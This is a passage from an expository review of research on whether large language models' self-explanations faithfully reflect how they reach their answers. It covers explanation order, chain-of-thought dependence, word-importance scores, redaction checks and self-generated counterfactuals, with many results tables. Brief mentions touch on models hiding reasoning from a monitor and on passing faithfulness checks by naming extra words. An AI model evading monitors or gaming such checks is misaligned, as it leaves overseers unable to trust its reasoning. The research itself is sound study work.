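Even under EP, ChatGPT's answer didn't always follow from its scores. One reviewer complained that the star spends the whole film in a coma, which is "never a good sign". The model gave "good" 0.8 and "sign" 0.6, against −0.5 for "never" and −0.7 for "coma". The scores for the whole sentence add up to 2.3, which would suggest a positive review, but the model then correctly classified the review as negative, with a confidence of 0.7. It can't have reached that answer by adding up the scores it had just written.

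### Checking the scores against other methods

Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scores with those from two older methods, occlusion and LIME. Occlusion deletes one word at a time, while LIME deletes many random combinations of words and fits a linear regression to the results to give each word a weight. LIME needed an average of 183 altered versions of each review and took about 20 minutes per explanation, whereas ChatGPT produced its scores along with its answer.

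The researchers then deleted words in the order of importance each method gave them. The table shows the results for the prompts that asked for a score for every word. The rank correlation measures whether the words a method ranks higher also have larger effects when each is deleted alone.

| Order | Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Flip rate (higher is better) | Words to flip (lower is better) | Rank correlation (higher is better) |
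|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EP | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| EP | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| EP | ChatGPT's own scores | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| PE | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| PE | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| PE | ChatGPT's own scores | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 | −0.01 |

No method did best on every measure. When ChatGPT explained before answering (EP), its own scores did best on comprehensiveness, LIME on sufficiency and words to flip, and occlusion on the flip rate. The short lists of top words didn't show a clearly better method either. Under EP, deleting all the words on ChatGPT's list changed 34% of the answers, compared with 40% for the same number of words chosen by LIME. When ChatGPT answered first (PE), both figures were 31%.

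The methods scored about equally well but disagreed a lot about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues suggest that the measures may be too blunt to tell a good explanation from a bad one, or that all three methods may be mediocre and may have missed a much better explanation. The rank correlations support the first reason. Occlusion ranks words by the same effect that the rank correlation checks, so it should have scored close to 1, but it scored 0.

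### Two prompts act as two models

Huang and colleagues warn against comparing the two orders' faithfulness results in the table. A model's output depends on its context as well as its weights, so the same weights with a different prompt are in effect a different model. ChatGPT's own scores reach a comprehensiveness of 0.27 under PE and only 0.19 under EP, but by this reasoning the gap doesn't show that PE explanations are more faithful. For the same reason, the researchers ran occlusion and LIME separately for each prompt, and had ChatGPT write out its scores every time even though they only needed its confidence.

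The other rows of the table support this. From EP to PE, comprehensiveness also rises for occlusion, from 0.15 to 0.20, and for LIME, from 0.17 to 0.27. Neither method uses ChatGPT's explanations, so better explanations can't be the cause. The flip rate, however, falls for all three methods, which would make the PE explanations look worse. Both shifts probably come from how the answers respond to deletions under each prompt.

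When ChatGPT explained before answering (EP), deleting a single word left its stated confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words, compared with 54.5% when it answered first (PE). The model tended to state round numbers, and it could often guess the missing word. It gave "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" a confidence of 0.90, and still gave 0.80 after "greatest" and "ever" were deleted.

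The scores in the explanations were coarse too. Reviews averaged 18.2 words, but ChatGPT used only 2.72 different scores per review under EP and 5.69 under PE. The researchers deleted words with the same score in random order, so much of the deletion order for an EP explanation was random, and the measures partly reflected that randomness instead of what ChatGPT had written.

The two prompts also elicited different kinds of scores. One review praised a "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier". ChatGPT gave "conflicted" −0.5 and "soldier" 0 under EP, but 0.8 and 0.7 under PE. Only the PE prompt asked how important each word was "to your classification", and ChatGPT seems to have responded by scoring importance instead of sentiment. In another PE example, it classified the review as negative without giving any word a negative score. Scoring importance is a simpler explanation than ChatGPT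 defending a positive verdict by counting every word in its favour. Because the wording of the request changed along with the order, the experiment can't show which change made the difference.

### The two orders across 75 models

The 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues is a better test of the effect of order, because it is far larger and keeps the rest of the prompt nearly constant. They found that explaining first typically doesn't improve accuracy, and that it doesn't improve faithfulness either. This agrees with their earlier result for the largest Llama 2 model, which lost more than ten points of accuracy on one task when it explained first.

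These are averages over datasets and prompts, and all three datasets contain short everyday questions. Siegel and colleagues suggest that EP doesn't make explanations more faithful here because the models don't need to reason in advance to answer such questions. For example, a model can probably tell that yogurt isn't a person without writing an explanation first. The result is a reason not to expect more faithful explanations from EP on simple classification tasks, but it is weak evidence about problems that a model can solve only by working through them.

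Order did change the models' confidence. They gave their answers higher probabilities under EP, because those probabilities depended on the explanations they had already written. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered first, it gave a probability of only 69.4% to its choice between a sentence about summers that are always rainy and one about summers that are always cold. In the ticket example, it explained first and gave its answer 100% both times. But the second explanation ended by naming the false sentence, so the model only had to repeat it. That 100% doesn't show that the model was certain before it wrote the explanation.

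The order affects any measure that uses the model's answer probabilities. Under PE, these probabilities show how uncertain the model is before it has written anything. Under EP, they show how uncertain it remains after writing its explanation. Suppose a model is almost evenly split between two lines of argument, and an inserted word tips it from one to the other. Under PE, its probability for the original answer might move from 52% to 48%. Under EP, the model writes a different explanation and the probability might drop from 100% to zero, which makes the word's slight influence look like a very large effect.

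Siegel and colleagues found fewer insertions with moderate effects under EP, as this would predict. The phi-CCT is less affected by the problem because it records only whether the answer changed, but it doesn't remove the difficulty Huang and colleagues identified.

### Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

None of these scores shows whether an EP answer was based on the explanation before it. To find out, researchers have to change the explanation. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues altered a model's chain of thought, for instance by adding a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed.

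Lanham and colleagues found that on some tasks the models' answers relied heavily on the written reasoning, while on others the models mostly ignored it. They also found, as Siegel and colleagues note, that a chain of thought raised accuracy substantially on mathematical problems but much less on other kinds of question. We would expect this if models use written reasoning mainly when they can't get the answer without it.

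Accuracy is only a rough guide to whether a model's answer depends on its explanation. If the model is equally accurate whether it explains before or after answering, the explanation may have had no effect, or it may have corrected some answers and made as many others wrong. Lower accuracy when the explanation comes first can also be a sign of dependence, because an explanation that had no effect on the answer couldn't make it wrong. Editing the explanation to see whether the answer changes is a more direct test, since the question and the instructions stay the same.

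Lanham and colleagues found that, on most of their tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the reasoning written before them. Larger models also score higher on the phi-CCT. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of faithfulness, and an explanation can describe the reasons for an answer more accurately even as the answer depends less on it. An overseer who wants to catch bad reasoning before it leads to an action needs the answer to depend on the explanation, whereas someone who wants to know why an application failed needs only an accurate description.

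An answer may survive the deletion of a reasoning step it depends on, because the model may be able to fill in the step from what it already knows. Tutek and colleagues (2025) later tested this dependence by making models unlearn individual reasoning steps, which targets the knowledge in the weights as well as the written text. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor on tasks that require a chain of thought. Siegel and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that their own tasks were too easy for order to matter. This finding and the results on mathematics together suggest that written reasoning is most worth reading on hard problems.

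### Models that reason before they answer

With a reasoning model, the prompter no longer fully controls the order. Even if the prompt asks for the answer first and the explanation second, the model writes its chain of thought, often called a reasoning trace, before either:

P(r | x) × P(y | x, r) × P(e | x, r, y)

Here r is the reasoning trace. The answer can depend on the trace, so the trace can have causal faithfulness. The explanation still comes too late to affect the answer, but whereas ordinary PE bases it only on the question and answer, this model can also draw on the trace, and may simply summarise it. Asking such a model to explain first adds a second explanation before the answer, but the trace may already have determined the answer by then.

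The trace may not be a better record of the decision than the visible explanation, even though it came first. Mayne and colleagues compared the two in the Qwen 3 models, whose full traces they could extract, by giving three observer models either one. Both improved the observers' predictions, but the visible explanations had a higher NSG throughout the family.

The researchers suggest two reasons. They had asked for the important features only in the explanation, and the traces averaged 722 words against 135 for the explanations, so an observer had to pick out the relevant part from a much longer text. Neither reason implies that the explanation is the more accurate record. A trace may contain everything that mattered along with several ideas the model considered and dropped, and an observer may not be able to tell them apart. The short explanation is better for anticipating the model's next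 answer, but someone checking whether the model considered something it shouldn't have may find evidence in the trace that the explanation leaves out.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also compares chains of thought with explanations written after the answer. Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive and in line with their own, but note that the study covers only one domain and uses changed questions that a language model wrote.

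If the trace were what made an explanation informative, more reasoning should produce better explanations. Mayne and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both of which have adjustable reasoning. The gain was small for Claude, where the highest setting did slightly better than no reasoning, and for GPT-5.2 the differences were within the margin of error. They also repeated their test of swapped explanations with these two models at each setting:

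| Reasoning setting | Claude's answers, Claude's explanations | Claude's answers, GPT-5.2's explanations | GPT-5.2's answers, GPT-5.2's explanations | GPT-5.2's answers, Claude's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 30.5% | 31.6% | 22.7% |
| Low | 37.8% | 31.3% | 35.6% | 30.9% |
| Medium | 37.1% | 32.2% | 36.9% | 30.3% |
| High | 39.8% | 33.4% | 36.4% | 30.7% |

The figures are NSG scores. Each model's own explanations were more useful at every setting, even with reasoning switched off, when the model had no trace to consult. The advantage didn't grow steadily with more reasoning. For GPT-5.2 it was largest with reasoning off, at 8.9 points, but this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 13.2 points).

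Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision process beyond what they have written in a trace. But their experiments randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, which allows another interpretation. When the explanation came first, the model computed its answer partly from that explanation, so its own explanation could have an advantage over another model's without any self-knowledge. Measuring the advantage separately for PE and EP would help settle this. If it came mainly from the EP cases, the explanations would be informative because they had shaped the answers.

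The length of the trace made little difference either. For eight proprietary models, Mayne and colleagues scored each explanation +1 if it corrected an observer's prediction, −1 if it made a correct prediction wrong and 0 if it changed nothing, and correlated these scores with trace length. All eight correlations were slightly negative, between −0.018 and −0.061. This doesn't show that long reasoning makes explanations worse, because harder questions may lead to longer traces and also be harder for the observer. The questions were yes-or-no judgements about short profiles, such as whether an employee is likely to leave, which a model can make without much reasoning. More reasoning might help more on problems where the answer depends on it.

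## Asking for important words, scores or redactions

A prompter can also specify the form of the explanation. The model can list the words that decided its answer, give every word a score, or copy the text with the decisive words blacked out, which researchers call a redaction. Because all three point to words in the question, they are easier than full-sentence explanations to test by deleting words. Madsen and colleagues see no reason to trust freer explanations that nobody can check this way.

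To list important words, the model only has to pick them, and software then finds them in the text. To redact, it has to copy the whole text and replace part of it. Madsen and colleagues suspect that this may be easier, because language models probably have built-in mechanisms for copying. Scores demand the most, since the model has to give a number to every word, even those that had no effect. Huang and colleagues found ChatGPT's scores coarse. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) point out that language models aren't designed to produce such numbers.

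Two requests for important words can also require very different answers. Madsen and colleagues asked for the most important words "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". Randl and colleagues asked for the most important phrase influencing the model's assessment. For a review that praises a film in every sentence, the first request calls for a long list and the second for a single phrase.

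### The self-consistency check

Madsen and colleagues test an explanation by applying it to the input and asking the model again. They call this a self-consistency check. For the review "The movie was boring but visually ok", it would go like this:

1. Ask the model for the sentiment of the review. It may answer "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown".
2. In a new session, ask for the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment. Suppose the model lists only "boring".
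3. Replace the listed words in the review, which gives "The movie was REDACTED but visually ok". If the prompt asked for a redaction, the model has already done this.
4. In another new session, ask the question from step 1 about the edited review.
5. Compare the answers. The list passes if the model can no longer classify the review. If the model still answers "negative", the list fails, because the remaining words were enough for that answer.

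Without the new sessions, a chat model might give the expected answer only because earlier messages had asked for it. The new sessions also keep the model from seeing its own answer when it lists the words, so the list is neither an EP nor a PE explanation. The model lists the words that matter for the sentiment in general, and the check shows whether they affect its own answer.

The marker and the "unknown" option address the trouble that Huang and colleagues had with ungrammatical fragments and refusals. The marker keeps the sentence intact, and the model can answer "unknown" when too much is missing. The check needs no probabilities or confidence scores, but it can only pass or fail each explanation, so measuring degrees of faithfulness requires averaging over many inputs.

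Madsen and colleagues applied the same check to inputs edited by the model, which pass if the model then gives the new answer that the prompt asked for. They discarded every input that the model had originally classified wrongly. Otherwise, a model that mistook a positive review for a negative one could pass by returning the review unchanged when asked to make it negative.

### Five models and four tasks

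The models were Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion), all several generations old. They judged film reviews from IMDB, answered multiple-choice questions about stories (MCTest), decided whether one text follows from another (RTE), and answered questions about a person's location in short artificial stories (bAbI-1).

No form of explanation was faithful on every task, even for a single model. The changed inputs from Llama 2 70B were faithful only for film reviews, while its word lists were faithful only on RTE and bAbI-1. The bAbI-1 result makes sense because only two words in each story matter, a person and a place. A long film review can express the same opinion many times, and a list that misses one instance may fail.

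Larger models usually did better, and the smaller versions of Llama 2 and Falcon wrote very poor word lists. But Mistral, which is just as small, was far better than every other model at naming the important words in film reviews. Falcon 40B did much better than the others at redacting film reviews and MCTest stories, but worse than Falcon 7B on bAbI-1.

A word list and a redaction should contain the same information, and their results were similar for Llama 2 70B. But Mistral did best with one and Falcon with the other, which suggests that the scores partly reflect how well each model handles the format. For example, a model may have trouble copying out a long review with a few words missing, even if it can report which words affected its decision.

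Madsen and colleagues found that the share of faithful explanations from Llama 2 70B hardly changed when they replaced "REDACTED" with "REMOVED" in the prompt or addressed the model in different ways. The explanations themselves may still have changed, because two prompts can produce different lists of important words that pass the faithfulness test equally often.

### How many words the model may name

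Siegel and colleagues objected that a model can pass the check by naming every word. Madsen and colleagues had already conceded this, though they didn't see their models do it. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) report that models came close in their first trials with one-sentence film reviews. Without precise instructions, a model would list 80% of the words, while people had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle then told the models to list no more words than people had marked. Llama 3.1 8B exceeded this limit in 4% of cases and Mistral 7B in 34%.

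Limiting the model to one word removes most of the problem. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) applied this limit to two versions of Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned variant of Llama 2, and discarded replies that broke it. The models judged the sentiment of social media posts, decided whether one sentence follows from another, and sorted news headlines by topic. The paper's check is also easier to pass than Madsen and colleagues', because the answer only has to change after the redaction. If the model listed "boring" in the earlier example and then called the redacted review positive, it would pass this check but fail theirs.

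Doi and colleagues then let the models use any number of words and later trained them to give better explanations. For the social media posts, the table shows how many explanations passed.

| Model | Form | One word, before training | One word, after training | Any number, before training | Any number, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | Word list | 12.0% | 30.0% | 21.6% | 45.1% |
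| Tulu 2 7B | Redaction | 10.2% | 27.1% | 7.4% | 15.4% |
| Tulu 2 7B | Changed input | 17.3% | 24.1% | 24.6% | 23.1% |
| Tulu 2 13B | Word list | 14.0% | 25.5% | 23.4% | 43.5% |
| Tulu 2 13B | Redaction | 11.0% | 20.4% | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| Tulu 2 13B | Changed input | 30.3% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 49.7% |

Before any training, the pass rate of the word lists rose by more than nine points in both models when they were allowed to list more words. This supports the objection of Siegel and colleagues. The models could score higher without knowing any more about their decisions, because each extra word the researchers removed gave the answer another chance to change.

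The best form again depended on the task. With one word and no training, both models did best with changed inputs for the social media posts, redactions for the sentence pairs, and word lists for the headlines. These comparisons are rough because swapping a word for its opposite is a stronger change than blacking it out.

A pass rate of 12% is less bad than it sounds, because many posts contain no single word that decides the answer. To find out how many posts do contain such a word, Doi and colleagues redacted each word in turn and measured how far the probability of the answer fell, as in the comprehensiveness score.

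Redacting the most influential word changed the smaller model's answer in 34.2% of 1,000 posts, while redacting the word the model named changed it in 12.4%. For the larger model, the rates were 30.4% and 13.4%. Because only two answers were possible, about a third is close to the highest score that any choice of word could achieve. When a single word was decisive, the models usually failed to name it.

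### Training a model to name the influential word

Doi and colleagues turned the influential words into training examples. Each example contained a text, the model's own answer, a request for an explanation and the reply the model should have given. For a word list, that reply was the influential word. For a redaction, it was the text with that word blacked out. For a changed input, it was the text with that word replaced by one that suited a different answer. They trained a separate version of each model for each form of explanation and each task, and mixed in some of the original training data so that the models could still follow other instructions.

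With one-word explanations, scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, form and task. Training the models on the correct answers brought little or no improvement, so the gains didn't come from practice at the tasks.

Some of the gains carried over to forms of explanation that the model hadn't been trained on. After training on word lists for the social media posts, the 13B model also wrote more faithful redactions and changed inputs for those posts. This is encouraging because a list names words that support the answer, while a changed input has to contradict it. The same training raised word-list scores by 7.2 points on the sentence pairs and 4.4 points on the headlines. Training on redactions or changed inputs didn't reliably help on other tasks. Only the models trained on word lists consistently improved at every explanation length from one to five words.

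Training also changed the answers the models had to explain. On the headlines, the accuracy of one trained version of the 13B model fell from 81.5% to 59.7%. A model that has become less sure of its answers may change them more readily when any word is removed, which would raise its score without better explanations. The results for the social media posts are more convincing, because the 13B model's accuracy rose there after training in all three forms.

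Doi and colleagues considered whether the models had merely learned a trick for passing the check. The faithful lists varied sensibly with the task, including "not" and "hate" for the social media posts and "Iraq" and "Google" for the headlines, so the models hadn't just memorised a stock of emotional words. But a person who had never seen the models would probably choose such words too.

### Choosing the words that people would choose

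Brandl and Eberle compared the models' word lists with words that people had marked as reasons for the correct answer. They also used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the model's score for its answer among the input words by working backwards through the network. The four models judged film reviews in English, Danish and Italian, and looked for signs of forced labour in English news articles. They had to explain only their correct answers.

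To measure how well two sets of words agree, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a person and a model each marked 30% of the words at random, they would agree on about 58% of the words, and kappa would be about zero. If they each marked 30% but agreed on 81% of the words, kappa would be about 0.55.

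On the English reviews, the lists from Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral agreed with people's at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60, while Mixtral's reached only 0.32 to 0.35. The words picked by LRP agreed only slightly or not at all with either people's choices or the models' lists. Agreement was lower on the news articles, especially for vague categories. Kappa reached 0.44 for physical and sexual violence but no more than 0.16 for abuse of vulnerability, where Llama 3.1 marked 23% of the words and people marked 5%.

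The models' lists were therefore the more plausible explanations, but they weren't more faithful. Brandl and Eberle masked the words from each source and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. It fell by about the same amount for the models' lists, the LRP words and the words chosen by people who knew nothing about the models. For one category, excessive overtime, masking the human choices lowered the probability more than masking Mistral's own list.

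LRP often gave the highest relevance to words in the instructions, such as the definition of a category. The model's word lists could not include these words because the prompt limited the lists to words from the review or article. The lists therefore could not show how far the prompt itself had determined the answer.

Randl and colleagues found a similar pattern with two Gemma models and Llama 3 8B. The models classified 200 food recall titles by hazard type and 200 film review extracts by sentiment. After each answer, the model had to quote as many phrases as people had marked. One extract said a film hints that it could be a blast, and Llama 3 quoted "Alas, these are only hints." The researchers compared the quotations with three methods that use the network's internal values.

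In the food recalls, one or two words such as "salmonella" determine the answer, and the quotations correlated with both the human choices and one of the internal methods. In the film reviews, the quotations matched the human choices exactly in some cases and not at all in others, and correlated with none of the internal methods. Yet when the researchers masked words in order of importance, the quotations and the human choices were both about as faithful as those methods. Randl and colleagues conclude that self-explanations are faithful because they imitate human judgement. That would fit these results, but neither study tested a case where imitation would fail, by planting a cause that people wouldn't think of.

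The result of a masking test can also depend on how the model responds to masked text. When Randl and colleagues masked an entire food recall, Gemma 2B always answered "biological". It had already given that answer for 30% of the recalls, so masking could not change those answers, whichever words the explanation named. An "unknown" option helps only if the model uses it, and Llama 3 replied that the text was missing for 83% of the masked recalls but only 19% of the masked reviews.

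Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests which remove words and compare predictions don't suit self-explanations at all, partly because language models are sensitive to small changes in their input. This is a good reason to distrust the absolute scores. Comparing two equally long lists of important words for the same answer is safer, because the model's sensitivity affects both scores.

### Scores that change with the prompt

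Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as the same camera. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B each had to give, in one reply, a yes-or-no answer, a score for every field or every word, and a changed pair of records that would reverse the answer.

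The researchers used a plain prompt, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt with ten solved examples. They then ranked the fields by score and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

Tau = (pairs of fields in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. The averages over ten datasets were:

| Prompts compared | ChatGPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 4.6 Sonnet |
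|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and reasoning | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Plain and examples | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Reasoning and examples | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

Claude's tau of 0.36 means that the rankings from two prompts agree on the order of about 68% of the pairs of fields, compared with 50% by chance. Teofili and colleagues take such figures as a sign that the explanations are unstable. But tau can't show whether a ranking changed only because the new prompt changed how the model decides.

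Another of the researchers' comparisons is stronger evidence against the scores. They asked each model to score whole fields and, in a separate request, single words. They then averaged the word scores within each field and compared the two rankings of the fields. The correlations were often close to zero. Averaging explains some of this, because a search algorithm's field and word scores also agreed only modestly, but they agreed better than the models' scores did.

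To measure faithfulness, Teofili and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% of fields, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and tracked how well the model still matched records. They report the area under the curve of matching performance against the share of fields removed. A smaller area is better, because removing the fields that matter should quickly lower performance. The table also includes LEMON and CERTA, two algorithms that query the model about many altered records.

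| Source of the field scores | ChatGPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 4.6 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, plain prompt | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Model, reasoning prompt | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Model, prompt with examples | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| LEMON | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| CERTA | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The prompt with examples gave the best self-explanations for all three models. The reasoning prompt's averages for ChatGPT-5 and Llama were slightly worse than the plain prompt's, although Teofili and colleagues describe it as an improvement for both models. Llama's average is poor because of one dataset, on which it scored 0.90.

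Both algorithms did far better than any prompt, whereas two other studies, by Brandl and Eberle and by Randl and colleagues, found no such advantage for LRP or the internal methods. The likely reason is that CERTA changes fields and counts how often the answer flips, which is close to what the faithfulness test measures. Similarly, when Doi and colleagues redacted every word in turn, they found influential words that the model hadn't named.

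With the plain and reasoning prompts, Claude's scores were also much less faithful when its answer was wrong than when it was correct, by almost 0.5 on the same scale. With examples, the difference fell to 0.09. The other two models showed almost no difference. Madsen and colleagues tested only explanations of correct answers, as did Brandl and Eberle, so their results may overstate how faithful explanations are when the answer is wrong, which is when a user most needs them.

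The algorithms take a lot of computation because every altered record requires another query to the model. Teofili and colleagues reduced this by collecting the fields that the model scored highest under each of the three prompts, keeping those that came up most often, and searching only those. With CERTA as the search method, this scored between 0.03 and 0.06, nearly as good as the full search, and the approach reduced computation by up to a factor of ten. The model's scores only have to be good enough to narrow the search, since the search then tests whether those fields affect the answer.

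## Asking what change to the input would alter the answer

A prompter can also ask the model to edit the input so that its answer would change. Researchers call the edited input a self-generated counterfactual. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, imagine a model that judges a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 to be at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have to change for the model to predict a low risk, and the model replies that a blood pressure of 110 would be enough.

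The clinician can test this reply with Madsen and colleagues' self-consistency check by opening a new session and describing the same patient with a blood pressure of 110. Unlike in the tests with inserted words or swapped cases, the model chooses the change, so it has to predict its own answer to the changed input.

### Validity and minimality

An edit is valid if the model gives the promised answer when it sees the edited input in a new session. It is minimal if no smaller edit would also have changed the answer. In symbols, where f(x) is the model's answer to input x and d is a measure of distance:

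minimal counterfactual = the x′ with the smallest d(x, x′) for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

A useful edit needs both properties. Replacing the patient with a healthy 30-year-old would probably be valid, but anyone could suggest that without knowing the model, and it wouldn't show whether age or blood pressure determined the answer. An invalid edit is worse, because the clinician might follow it, lower the patient's blood pressure to 110, and find that the model still predicts a high risk.

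Validity is easy to test, but minimality requires finding the nearest input that changes the answer, and a paragraph of ordinary text has too many possible edits to try them all. Mayne and colleagues therefore used small tables of data, in which they could try every possible input. They measured the size of an edit with Gower's distance:

d = average over all features of (change in the feature ÷ range of the feature)

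In one task, the model decides whether a house costs more than $1,500,000. DeepSeek-R1 70B answered "above" for the following house, and the researchers then asked it to revise the data so that its answer would be "below".

| Feature | Possible values | Original | Model's edit | Change ÷ range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area (square feet) | 500 to 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 ÷ 9,500 = 0.63 |
| Bedrooms | 1 to 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
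| Bathrooms | 1 to 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| Floors | 1 to 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 |

The average of the last column is 0.41. Suppose the nearest house that the model would price below $1,500,000 is the same house with 6,500 square feet, at a distance of 0.04. The edit then went 0.37 further than necessary, which Mayne and colleagues call its excess distance. If the model had suggested 7,500 square feet, the edit would have been very small but invalid.

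### Large edits by default, tiny ones on request

The 2025 study covered seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 70B. Besides house prices, the models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, given their age and education, and whether a patient had heart disease, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers generated every combination of the features, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, and collected each model's answers to all of them. They then knew exactly where a model's answers changed, which they call its decision boundary.

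Each model then edited every input under two prompts. The plain prompt asked it to revise the data so that its answer would have been the other one. The minimal prompt asked for the smallest change that would do this, explained how to calculate Gower's distance, and told the model to land just across its own decision boundary. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

| Task | Prompt | Valid edits | Excess distance of valid edits | Edits that were exactly minimal |
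|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Plain | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Minimal | 36% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Plain | 96% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House prices | Minimal | 20% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Plain | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Minimal | 27% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

Under the plain prompt, the models' edits nearly always changed their answer, but were far larger than necessary. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1,500,000, it chose the largest house allowed in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Edits this large pass the test but reveal little about what the answer depends on.

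Under the minimal prompt, most edits were too small to change the answer. The few valid edits had a low excess distance, partly because many started close to the boundary, where a tiny change was enough. For Llama 3.3 70B, the same pattern appeared with three other measures of distance and with 20 rewordings of each prompt.

The minimal prompt is hard to satisfy, because even a model that estimated its decision boundary with only small random errors would make edits too small to change its answer about half the time. The models fell short more often than that, so their edits tended to be too small as well as imprecise. But excess distance covers only valid edits, as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge, so the scores don't show how far the invalid edits were from changing the answer.

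### Asking the model to predict its own answer

Mayne and colleagues tested whether these failures arose because the models' answers were too erratic to have a clear boundary. They tried 50 wordings of the income question on Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50. Trouble comparing distances may have held back the weaker models, which picked the closest of four houses only 58% to 72% of the time. But o3 always picked the right house, and under the minimal prompt it still changed its answer in only 32% to 50% of cases.

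The remaining explanation was that the models didn't predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces on the house task and found none in which the model explicitly tried to. The model reasoned about what makes houses expensive, and often wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model.

They then gave DeepSeek-R1 70B a prompt that spelled out the missing steps:

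1. Propose an edit.
2. Imagine seeing the edited data in a new session and predict your answer.
3. Check whether that answer differs from the original one.
4. If it does, move the edit closer to the original. If it doesn't, move it further away.
5. Repeat this for at least five different edits.
6. Choose the closest edit that you predict would change your answer.

A search algorithm works in much the same way, but at step 2 it queries the model instead of relying on the model's guess, as this prompt does. The prompt made little difference. Validity on the house task rose from 21.4% to 23.3%, while the excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. The model now predicted its own answers, but the researchers noticed that these predictions were often wrong.

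Mayne and colleagues suggest that training has not pushed models to learn this skill. The first stage rewards knowledge of the outside world, and later stages never reward a model for predicting what it would do in a separate session. They leave open whether models could learn the skill, and think it would require new training objectives. The experiment by Doi and colleagues is somewhat encouraging, since training nearly doubled the share of valid one-word edits that the larger Tulu 2 model wrote for social media posts.

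The test of the six-step prompt covered only one model and one task, and the model didn't always carry out the steps. In a published trace, it compared the distances of four edits but predicted its answer for only one of them.

These results can be reconciled with the NSG experiments of 2026, also led by Mayne, in which explanations helped observers predict a model's other answers. Learning that a model relies heavily on age can help an observer even if neither the observer nor the model can identify the age at which the answer would change.

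### Does the edited text produce the promised answer?

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models on six datasets, which included ordinary text as well as descriptions of people. The models came from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

With the plain prompt, the researchers asked the model to revise the input so that its answer would change to a particular target. With the rationale prompt, they first asked for the words, phrases or sentences that had led to the original answer, then told the model to change only those, and as little as possible. They tested every edit both in a new session and with the earlier conversation still visible. The table gives the median score of the seven models, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

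| Dataset | What the model decides | Plain prompt, new session | Plain prompt, conversation visible | Rationale prompt, new session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Whether to grant a person a loan, medical treatment and so on | 84% (33–90) | 67% (9–90) | 47% (17–84) |
| FolkTexts | Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 53% (0–100) | 99% (0–100) | 37% (0–69) |
| Twitter Financial News | Whether a post is bearish, bullish or neutral | 82% (65–88) | 94% (35–100) | 80% (52–93) |
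| SST2 | Whether a film review is positive | 94% (42–99) | 86% (32–100) | 83% (24–95) |
| GSM8K | The answer to a school maths problem | 4% (0–13) | 54% (17–86) | 4% (0–74) |
| MGNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 72% (23–91) | 86% (29–98) | 72% (33–91) |

The zeros for FolkTexts come from the smaller Gemma model, which hardly ever produced a usable edit there. The 74% for maths problems is also unreliable, because the same model scored only 1% when the researchers allowed slightly more randomness in its output.

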